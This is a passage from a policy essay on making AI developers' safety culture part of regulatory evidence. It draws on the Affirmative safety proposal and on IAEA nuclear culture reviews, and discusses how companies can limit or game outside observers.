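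A regulator could go further and make culture part of the evidence a company must provide. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers to show that they keep each major risk below a limit set by regulators. Their illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. They list safety culture, information security and emergency readiness among the kinds of evidence a developer could offer.

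Safety culture predicts even ordinary injuries only weakly, so a culture review could not support a risk estimate like 1 in 100,000. But it could help a regulator decide how far to trust the developer's other evidence. A test result is more credible if it comes from a team that has reported unwelcome results before without repercussions.

The natural model for a safety culture review is the IAEA's method for nuclear plants, which combines documents, surveys, interviews, group discussions and observation of people at work. Reviewers first try to describe how people behave and why, then compare this with a standard. Some of this would transfer easily to AI. For example, a reviewer could sit in on a launch meeting and note who speaks, who interrupts and what happens after someone disagrees. Setting the standard would be harder, because AI researchers lack the broad agreement on good practice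 that nuclear reviewers have. The reviews would also have to be more frequent. A two-year interval suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company may release several generations of models in two years.

People behave better when they are being observed, and a company can schedule its difficult meetings for days when observers are away. It can also choose a friendly observer or limit what the observer examines. OpenAI set such a limit when it asked METR and Redwood Research to look at a single week in July. Observers who stay for a long time make friends and may start to find the company's habits normal, so it helps to change some of the team every year. Observers should publish a list of what they asked to see and what the company refused, so that readers can judge how much the observers' approval is worth.
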